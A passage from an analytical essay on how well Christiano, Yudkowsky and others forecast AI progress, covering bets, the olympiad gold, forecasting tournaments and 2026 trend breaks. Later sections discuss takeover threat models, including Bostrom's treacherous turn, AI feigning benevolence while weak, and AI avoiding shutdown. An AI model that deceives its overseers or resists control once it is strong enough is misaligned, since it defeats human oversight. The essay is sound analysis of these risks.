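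He should also do well over time if he is right. Two successes slightly more than make up for one break, since 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. If trends do hold 80% of the time, the odds move towards him by a little over a quarter of a bit per trend on average, so about a dozen independent trends would shift them tenfold. Trends in AI are seldom independent, so in practice he would need more. But if both forecasters say 80%, the likelihood ratio is one whatever happens, and we learn nothing about which of them understands AI better.

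Christiano's firmest predictions, however, came with conditions. He expects small steps in fields where many people are already working hard and a lot of money is at stake. When someone points to a large jump, he can reply that the field was too small or too neglected. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he looked for a future event on which Christiano would have strong opinions, he heard that the present world was too unlike the one Christiano was describing. Christiano agreed that AI companies were not yet earning enough for his claims about well-funded fields to apply in full. Yudkowsky called it "a bit of a shame" that Christiano's view could not be falsified yet, since Yudkowsky thought the world might end before most AI labs had paid for themselves.

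This complaint is fair, but the exemption shrinks as the industry grows, as Christiano himself said. Smaller and smaller jumps would surprise him, and he expected that within a few years he would be very surprised by a single clever idea worth even a fourfold increase in computing power.

### A test that Yudkowsky lost

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought a new result might be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of present-day AI. EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, while MuZero, an earlier system from DeepMind, had trained on 200 million. If the two had reached the same level of skill, EfficientZero would have been 2,000 times as efficient.

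They had not reached the same level, and MuZero's designers had not been trying to learn from so little play. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, estimated that the real improvement over the most efficient version of MuZero was about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain would be unremarkable. Yudkowsky agreed that if the estimate was right, the result did not count against Christiano's view at all. DeepMind then published a similar method, which suggested that outsiders had not overtaken it after all.

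Yudkowsky conceded the point, writing, "You win a Bayes point." He said that his own model of AI had allowed such a jump, that Christiano's had implied it shouldn't happen, and that it mostly hadn't.

This exchange is good evidence that the two views predict different things before a catastrophe, because both men agreed which view the result favoured. But a single result like this is weak evidence for either view. A fourfold gain in a year is the kind of unsurprising result that shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.6 in the example above, and the actual factor could easily be smaller. Christiano complained that people notice only the surprises and forget to count such results at all. He thought he should get some credit "every time something looks boring to me".

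### Why they could not agree on more bets

The main difficulty was that each man thought his view fitted the present world well, so each would forecast the next point on a graph from the points already on it. Yudkowsky imagined an exchange in which he points out that the time AI takes to pass from human to superhuman level has been getting shorter. Christiano calls it a fine trend and bets that it will continue. Yudkowsky protests that it is *his* trend, and that Christiano ought to predict that the time will stay constant. Christiano answers that he is allowed to follow trends like anybody else.

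Cotra tried to get around this by proposing a bet on whether more than a certain number of performance measures in a basket would break above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea of betting on many measures at once in principle, but he expected most measurable trends to hold, partly because researchers work to improve whatever score people are watching. He thought the scores would keep rising smoothly while becoming less accurate measures of the abilities they were supposed to reflect. He expected the breaks he cared about to show up better in people's sense of how intelligent a system was, which is much harder to bet on.

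Economic value didn't help either. Christiano wanted to use it to decide which breakthroughs mattered, because it was the one general measure that might avoid arguments about particular cases. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and inertia to keep AI from earning much even if it was extremely capable. Christiano concluded that this view removed many of the clearest differences between their forecasts.

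Each blamed the other for the lack of progress. Christiano mainly complained that Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go had surprised people like Christiano. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for that, he had to say something in advance about what he expected next. Christiano was prepared to accept that their disagreement had no observable consequences yet, but then neither of them should claim that events had proved him right.

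Yudkowsky took some of the blame but complained that Christiano spent too little time describing concrete events and saying whether they fitted his view. He also saw no reason why someone who found the future hard to predict should have to produce a rival forecast for everything. He wanted to see Christiano beat good general forecasters, which he thought would be impressive even if he had never predicted the opposite himself.

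Christiano's argument is stronger about the past. Someone who would not have been very surprised by any of a range of outcomes can't claim much credit for predicting the one that occurred. But Yudkowsky is right that he doesn't need to answer a narrow forecast with an equally narrow one. If Christiano gives an event a probability of 80% and Yudkowsky gives it 50%, both forecasts can be scored.

Yudkowsky suggested a looser approach, listing events that would make the world feel more like his story or more like Christiano's. For example, companies spending $10 trillion to train a single model would be a big victory for Christiano. For his own side, Yudkowsky offered a computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI had much effect on economic growth. Christiano gave a one in three chance that such a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of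 a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if the end was fairly far off, and 40% if it was about five years away.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay low until the end, so his forecast and Christiano's can be roughly compared. On these numbers, a proof that arrives before growth takes off would favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, which is at most one bit of evidence. Both men also gave reasons to discount such a proof. Christiano soon said that it would not be very surprising, because mathematics might be easier for AI than much economically useful work. Yudkowsky suspected that methods still far from AGI might be able to produce one. Even a proof of such a famous conjecture would therefore be weak evidence about which of them is right.

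### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky explains why he is confident about the end but vague about how it comes. In the 2021 talks, he compared AI to something rising through the atmosphere, and his more confident claims were about what happens once it is above the turbulence. Barnett called this defence a cop-out, and several people took it up in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy.

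One of their examples was Stockfish 16, a chess program far stronger than any person. No human can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Barnett responded by asking why building an AGI should mean playing a game against it that only one side can win, and why all humans should be treated as one player and all AIs as the other. Barnett also asked whether the AI wants to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or just ending up with more resources. These questions are most of what people disagree about with AGI, whereas in chess the rules and the program's design settle them before the first move.

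Another example was that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single reading. He thought a fair parallel would be the claim that the climate of 2040 is harder to predict than the climate of 2100, and he thought that claim was false.

A commenter had an ingenious answer to this, using an example in which the later date is easier to predict. Suppose the Gulf Stream will collapse sometime before 2095, with 2050 as the middle estimate. Then we can be more than 95% sure it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure it will still be flowing in 2040.

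The example works because it treats the collapse as both permanent and almost certain to happen eventually. Human extinction is also permanent, so someone who already knew that AI would cause it, but not when, could reasonably be more confident about 2100 than about 2040. But this cannot help show that AI *will* cause it. All the confidence about 2100 comes from assuming that the collapse will happen eventually, and Barnett rejects the equivalent assumption about AI.

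The example from chemistry was better. Chemists can often predict the stable state in which a reaction will end, while the unstable states along the way are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted this example because, as with the radioactive atom, strong evidence supports the prediction. He added that even if the arrival of AGI led to some equilibrium, we would need further evidence that everyone is dead in it.

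Another commenter made the same point as the critic who said that anyone predicting an asteroid strike should know where in the sky to look. Someone who knows how events will end, the commenter argued, should know at least something about what will happen before then. People who predicted that COVID-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month. Forecasts of the climate in 2100 nearly always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. On this view, it is fair to demand a few predictions that come specifically from MIRI's theory, though not whatever predictions one likes.

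Someone else replied that Leonardo da Vinci guessed people would fly because birds do, centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane and without knowing what one would look like. Barnett accepted the equivalent claims about AI, that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he did not see how they led to a chance of doom above 80% this century.

Whether the asteroid or the chemical reaction is the better comparison depends on how a forecaster predicts the outcome. An astronomer predicts an impact by calculating the asteroid's path, so she can also say where it will be beforehand. A chemist can predict how a reaction will end by working out which possible final state is most stable, without knowing the steps in between. Yudkowsky's argument is closer to the chemist's, because he starts from what a superintelligence would be able to do and what it would want, and largely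 ignores how people come to build it. It is therefore a little unfair to ask him to predict what we will see before a catastrophe.

But chemists trust their method because it has correctly predicted the outcomes of many other reactions. Nobody has watched a civilisation build a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky has no such record, and his confidence has to come from the theory behind his forecast.

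### Ngo's demand for advance predictions

In September 2021, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence relies on. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that any system good enough at solving new problems will work roughly like this, and that this is what makes a system with the wrong goals so dangerous.

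Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. He thought it would be very strange for a theory to make such strong claims about things nobody can verify yet but not help people understand anything they can verify now. He also warned that when an elegant theory fits the known facts, people can easily overestimate how much those facts support it. He thought asking for advance predictions was about the only reliable protection against this.

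Yudkowsky answered that deep theories mostly predict things people already know for shallower reasons. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that without evolution there would be no reason for people not to long to roll down hills instead, though a sceptic will call the prediction common sense. He also said that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, that we have already seen what both can do, and that people who refuse to reason from them rely on other theories without admitting it. He said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, but he treated this as an unrealistic wish.

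His one prediction was that an AI trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will come to value some outcomes more than others, weigh them by likelihood, and divide its limited resources accordingly.

Ngo was not satisfied, and later explained that he wanted advance predictions mainly to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Expected utility theory is well defined in some very limited artificial settings, but he was not sure that it still meant anything definite when Yudkowsky applied it to the rest of the world. He compared this to cultural evolution. Cultures do change in a way that resembles natural selection, but that does not mean everything we know about genes applies to a world in which AI systems shape culture.

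Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating two different kinds of theory alike. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict where they would find Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, so it makes little sense to ask for a similar prediction from it. The proper question is whether some particular thing in the world fits it. The distinction is reasonable, but Yudkowsky still has to show that future AI systems will fit expected utility theory closely enough to support his conclusions, which is close to what Ngo was asking.

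John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered the challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which wastes energy if it does both at once. Wentworth predicted that researchers could assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell would suppress any reaction that used up more value than it produced. He expected any exception to give the cell some benefit that researchers had overlooked. If they looked for that benefit and didn't find it, he would count the exception as strong evidence against the theory.

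This is a proper advance prediction, and he said what would count as failure. But it has no bearing on the dispute about AI, since bacteria could be perfectly efficient whether AI takes off slowly or suddenly and whether it turns out well or badly. Yudkowsky's own prediction is more relevant, and it could count against the view that AI will remain a passive tool. But it doesn't distinguish his view from that of Christiano, who also expects AI systems to become capable of deliberately taking power.

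## How the near-term predictions have fared

Christiano lost the olympiad bet. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had earned just enough points for a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems.

### What the olympiad bet was worth

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

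| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability Yudkowsky gave | 16% | 84% |
| Probability Christiano gave | 8% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

The gold was therefore one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Its absence would have been only about an eighth of a bit of evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely.

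Neither man could have expected to learn much. By Yudkowsky's odds, he had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing an eighth of a bit, for an expected gain of about a twentieth of a bit.

The bet may be worth even less than one bit of evidence. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have raised Yudkowsky's standing by about 5% instead of doubling it. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really want to know whose model of AI is right.

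Yudkowsky's win was also only relative to Christiano. A prediction market on the question stood at 58% early on, until one reader bet it down to 40%. Anyone who had forecast 58% would have scored almost two bits better than Yudkowsky. Another reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

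Christiano wrote down beforehand how losing would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He would also suspect that he had been overconfident about the future.

Christiano also said that a loss would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, or whether trends are a good guide, because few people had invested in theorem proving, it had little economic value, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He thought plenty of other questions did bear on those points, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one on which they disagreed. According to a footnote, they also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could take the larger risk. They found no "clean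 disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

The one bet they made was on a subject where Christiano had already said his theory applied only weakly. His loss therefore counts less against the theory, but a win would also have done little to support it.

Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem in at least one of the four years. He would normally count problem 6 as the hardest, and in 2025 neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so the two men's forecasts can't be compared on it. But Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his views less than a gold with it.

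### An unusually easy paper

The medal showed little about what AI could newly do, according to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below.

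AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved four of the six problems at the international contest, including one rated 40. The reliability of the 2025 result impressed Epoch AI, because each company could submit only one answer per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

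Christiano anticipated this possibility in 2022, when he wrote that AI would have four contests to try, that one would probably be fairly easy, and that most of the chance of a gold came from getting an easy contest.

Epoch's argument does not cancel Yudkowsky's bit, because Epoch compared the result with what AI could do in the spring of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% reflected what he expected in 2022. AI's progress in mathematics should have surprised anyone who shared his 2022 expectations, but most of the surprise should have come before July 2025, as each new system did a little better than the last.

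AI solved four International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024 and five, mostly easier ones, in 2025, gaining much of the necessary skill in between. Yudkowsky was closer about the date, but the medal came through the kind of small steps that gradualists expect.

### A larger sample of forecasters

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on those 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

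Both groups underestimated AI. A summary by the institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
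| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Christiano's 8% was thus close to the experts' average and well above the superforecasters'. The four outcomes are far from independent, since a single mistake about the general speed of AI progress would skew all four forecasts. The experts' advantage must therefore be much smaller than the ratio of about 65 to 1, or six bits, that we would get by multiplying the four likelihood ratios.

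The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy, but even the combined forecast did not beat the trend line. As Christiano has argued, a gradualist who correctly predicts that a trend will continue deserves credit against someone who doubted it. But extending the trend line would have produced the same prediction, so the success is poor evidence that the gradualist understands why the trend continues.

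The institute also compared people's accuracy on these questions with their beliefs about long-run dangers, including the risk from AI by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the better forecasters were about as worried as the worse ones.

The tournament's good short-run forecasters were split between optimists and pessimists in much the same proportions as everyone else. An optimist might argue that people who share his outlook have been right about the last three years, so we should trust them about the decisive moment. A pessimist might say the same of people who expected fast progress. Both arguments assume that people who are right about the near future tend to be right about the distant future. The tournament can't test that directly, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

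The finding has limits. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and someone can understand AI well but make poor forecasts about hydrogen. Many of the others concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so they do little to separate skilled forecasters from the rest. There could still be a correlation too small to detect in such data. The institute describes its evidence as limited so far and expects to learn more when another set of questions comes due in 2030. One of those is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

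### What would change people's minds by 2030

The institute had already tried a more direct approach in 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Everyone in the worried group was a domain expert, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, arguing and making forecasts, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

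The results came out in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

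The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their beliefs about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

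Raising a probability from 0.12% to 20% takes nearly eight bits of evidence. The olympiad bet yielded one bit in four years, and at that rate the change would take about thirty years even if every result pointed the same way.

The study also helps explain why the two sides find each other's evidence unimpressive. The worried group cared most about questions on alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from near-term economic effects or progress in most AI capabilities. Yet Christiano and Yudkowsky spent most of their time looking for a bet on these subjects, and most public forecasts are about them.

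The groups were much closer on longer-term risk. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement about risk this century is therefore about how quickly that change will come.

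Rosenberg (2025) has since published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but most of the questions remain open until 2030. The institute has also left open whether, and how much, people should trust a group's views about 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030. The tournament's later finding about accuracy gives some reason not to trust those views very much.

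### The acceleration of 2026

Evidence from 2026 fits less well with forecasts of steady progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

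Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Ajeya Cotra had tried to arrange a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021. The data cover 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A linear extrapolation made at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

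The break may have an ordinary explanation. A commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, with far more computing power. On this account, the flat part of the curve was the anomaly. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the same data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. This gives gw's explanation some support. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because the test set was small.

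AI improved a great deal during those flat years, but mostly in ways that pretraining loss does not measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

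The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, does reflect both stages, and it also shows an acceleration, though an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability by fitting various curves and checking how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering). In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist dates the change in the index to the middle or end of 2024, when its slope roughly doubled, and says the slope was fairly constant before and after.

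That comment also separates the companies, showing that progress sped up in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR puts the later acceleration at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own index. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of it, but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, each company's rate of progress has doubled once, and there is no reason to expect the doublings to compound.

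The measures give different results for 2026. In a research note of 5 December, METR tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the Epoch and MCI indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output.

A more basic problem is that the shape of all these curves depends on the scale of the graph, and nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. Two measures that share this defect may both show an acceleration without confirming each other. This is as much a problem for gradualists who point to a trend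 that has held as for pessimists who point to a break in one.

### Whether a break counts against gradualism

An upward break clearly counts against a prediction of a straight line, but the leading gradualists did not make that prediction. Even the slow takeoff Christiano expects is a curve that keeps getting steeper.

Carl Shulman, another gradualist, was explicit about this in the 2021 talks, in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He expected AI to speed up the development of AI hardware and software, which would speed up AI in turn. His default forecast included "crazy scale-up at the end". What he thought unlikely was an additional event at the same moment, in which someone finds a new algorithm that causes an unprecedented jump in performance and has no cruder predecessors. (Gradualism didn't make Shulman an optimist either. Cotra remarked that he thought doom more likely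 than Christiano did.)

A break in the trend would count against Shulman's view if a sudden leap from a single discovery had caused it. None of the proposed explanations quite fits that description. Shulman predicted that AI would help with research, and two years of accumulated work isn't a single discovery. Reasoning training comes closest, but it doubled the speed of improvement on the Epoch index without producing a sudden leap.

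Christiano's version of gradualism faces a harder test, because it predicts smooth progress in whatever many people are working hard to improve. Cotra's example from aviation was the cost of travelling a mile, rather than the height of the first flight. AI companies work hard to reduce pretraining loss, so it is a much fairer test of his prediction than an olympiad. A sevenfold change in speed within a few months looks bad for his view.

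A gradualist can reply with gw's explanation that OpenAI was making up for lost time. That may well be true, but it implies that loss should soon go back to falling more slowly, once OpenAI has caught up. If AI's contribution to research is the main cause, the fast rate should continue or increase. A year or two of further data should help to tell these explanations apart.

Yudkowsky deserves some credit, since his outlook allowed for more broken trends than Christiano's did. But he gave no probabilities, so we can't say how much credit. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a fair criticism of people who treat a smooth curve as a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but it also applies to his own side.

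Allowing for accelerating progress also weakens the gradualist case for reassurance. Intermediate stages help only if people have time to work on the problems that appear in them. If the stages pass in weeks, progress may be continuous, as gradualists predict, and still leave too little time to respond.

Christiano has become much more alarmed about timing. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that by November 2026 Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, someone could build a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Christiano also gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He had earlier put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future at 46%. The 50% and 46% estimates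 refer to different things, but they suggest that his view of the danger's timing has changed far more than his view of its size.

### Erdil's forecasts

Ege Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories. Erdil has himself made some predictions with dates, in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

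Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance that AI will make its own development explosively fast within three years, using roughly the existing computing power and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

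These forecasts differ enough for the outcome to be informative. If the explosion comes on time, it will favour Kokotajlo's view of the speed of AI by a factor of at least 2.5, and by 5 or more if Erdil's true figure is 10%. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil's view by a factor of at least 1.6. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down, so a slowdown would leave the question unsettled.

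Erdil has met the standard that he and his co-authors set for Yudkowsky and Soares, at least on the speed of progress. But an AI that folds laundry in 2027 would be no more surprising to someone who expects a catastrophe than to someone who doesn't. The two men also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people once they far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much we can infer about that from the good behavior of present systems. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 address neither question.

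## Whether success so far says anything about the decisive moment

Suppose that Erdil's forecasts for 2027 all come true, and that other gradualists' forecasts do too. A defender of the sharp-threshold view could admit that they understand the pace of AI better than he does and still not change his mind about how it ends. He could argue:

1. Gradualists have a good record on trend claims, such as the claim that each new model will follow instructions better than the last.
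2. The dispute is about a carry-over claim, that alignment will still hold when an AI could take control if it tried.
3. "Alignment techniques work" and "alignment techniques work until an AI could take control" lead people to expect the same record up to that moment.
4. The record therefore gives no reason to prefer the first claim to the second.

If this is right, gradualists have taken more risks with their forecasts but gained nothing that helps answer the question people care about most. The fourth step follows from the third by Bayes's rule. But claims that fit the same record need not be equally credible, and the third step holds for only some versions of the sharp-threshold view.

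### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem. Suppose a stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2030.

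Nobody expects to find a blue emerald, but it is hard to explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox means that people can learn from experience only if they distinguish "projectible" descriptions, which they may extend from observed cases to unobserved ones, from descriptions they may not extend. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers the complaint that "grue" (green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue) refers to a particular time. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would make the same complaint about "green", which in their language means grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is projectible because people have relied on it in far more past predictions than "grue".

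"Aligned until it could take control" looks a lot like "grue". Each matches a simpler description, "aligned" or "green", exactly until a point that nobody has reached. If this resemblance were all that mattered, we could dismiss the sharp-threshold view as easily as we dismiss the prediction that emeralds found after some future date will be blue.

But some things do change at a certain point. Water stays liquid as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, and someone who had never seen ice might find it perverse to suggest that it would freeze at 0°C. They would be wrong, because there is a physical reason for water to freeze at that temperature, though there is no such reason for emeralds to change in 2030. So anyone who holds the sharp-threshold view needs to explain why AI systems would behave differently once they could win.

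### The treacherous turn

The best-known reason comes from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. Smarter versions make fewer mistakes, and the public concludes from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out and it destroys them.

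In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well because it is weak, and stops once it is strong enough to get what it wants without anyone's cooperation. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two abilities that could cause this. The AI might become able to take what it wants by force instead of trading for it. It might also become able to resist its operators, and then it would no longer need to seem friendly to keep them from shutting it down or changing its goals.

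When people told Barnett that Bostrom had predicted AI would seem easier and easier to control until the turn, he replied that this would be a good rebuttal only if today's language models were pretending to be benevolent as part of a long-term plan. He doesn't think they are. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he allows that GPT-4's decency could be fake, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as it would in a person. He also grants that GPT-4 being easy to align does not immediately imply that smarter AIs will be.

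Even if Barnett is right about current models, he has ruled out only the kind of treacherous turn that involves pretence. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and charming and by making money, and it does these things sincerely. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until it has that idea, there is no secret plan to discover. This version is harder to test than the one about pretence, but it also assumes more. The AI must have learned a crude substitute for what its developers meant by "happy", whereas Barnett's claim about generalisation is that models learn something much closer to the intended meaning.

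Barnett and colleagues may be right that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their theories once chatbots turned out to be friendly, but Bostrom did not need to. Years before the first successful chatbot, he published the prediction that an AI would be increasingly cooperative while it was weak. The friendliness of chatbots therefore doesn't count against his view, but it doesn't support his view over the optimists' either, since they also expected it.

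### A threshold in ten doublings

A simple model shows when a good record should reassure people. Suppose we assign a 50% chance to alignment holding at every level of capability and a 50% chance to it failing beyond repair at some threshold. If there is a threshold, it is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten doublings of capability. Four doublings then pass without such a failure.

If alignment always holds, this result was certain. If there is a threshold, it had a 60% chance, because six of the ten possible places for the threshold still lie ahead. The probability of the sharp view is now:

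**(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375**

The sharp view has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, which is about three-quarters of a bit of evidence. (This counts survival as evidence, setting aside the problem that a fatal failure would leave no witnesses.)

In the model, the chance of disaster in the next doubling also rises with each safe one. At the start it was half of one tenth, or 5%. After four safe doublings it is 37.5% of one sixth, or 6.25%. People should then be less worried that there is a threshold but slightly more worried about the next step, because any threshold must lie in one of the six places left. After nine safe doublings, the probability of the sharp view would be down to 9%, and the chance of disaster in the tenth would also be 9%, since that would be the only place left.

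Now suppose we define the threshold as the point at which an attempt to take control would succeed. Nobody has built an AI that could do this, so we were certain to see the record we have so far, whether or not alignment will fail at that point. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the probability stays at 50% however many doublings pass before an AI could succeed.

The effect of the same four doublings on people who start with different opinions is:

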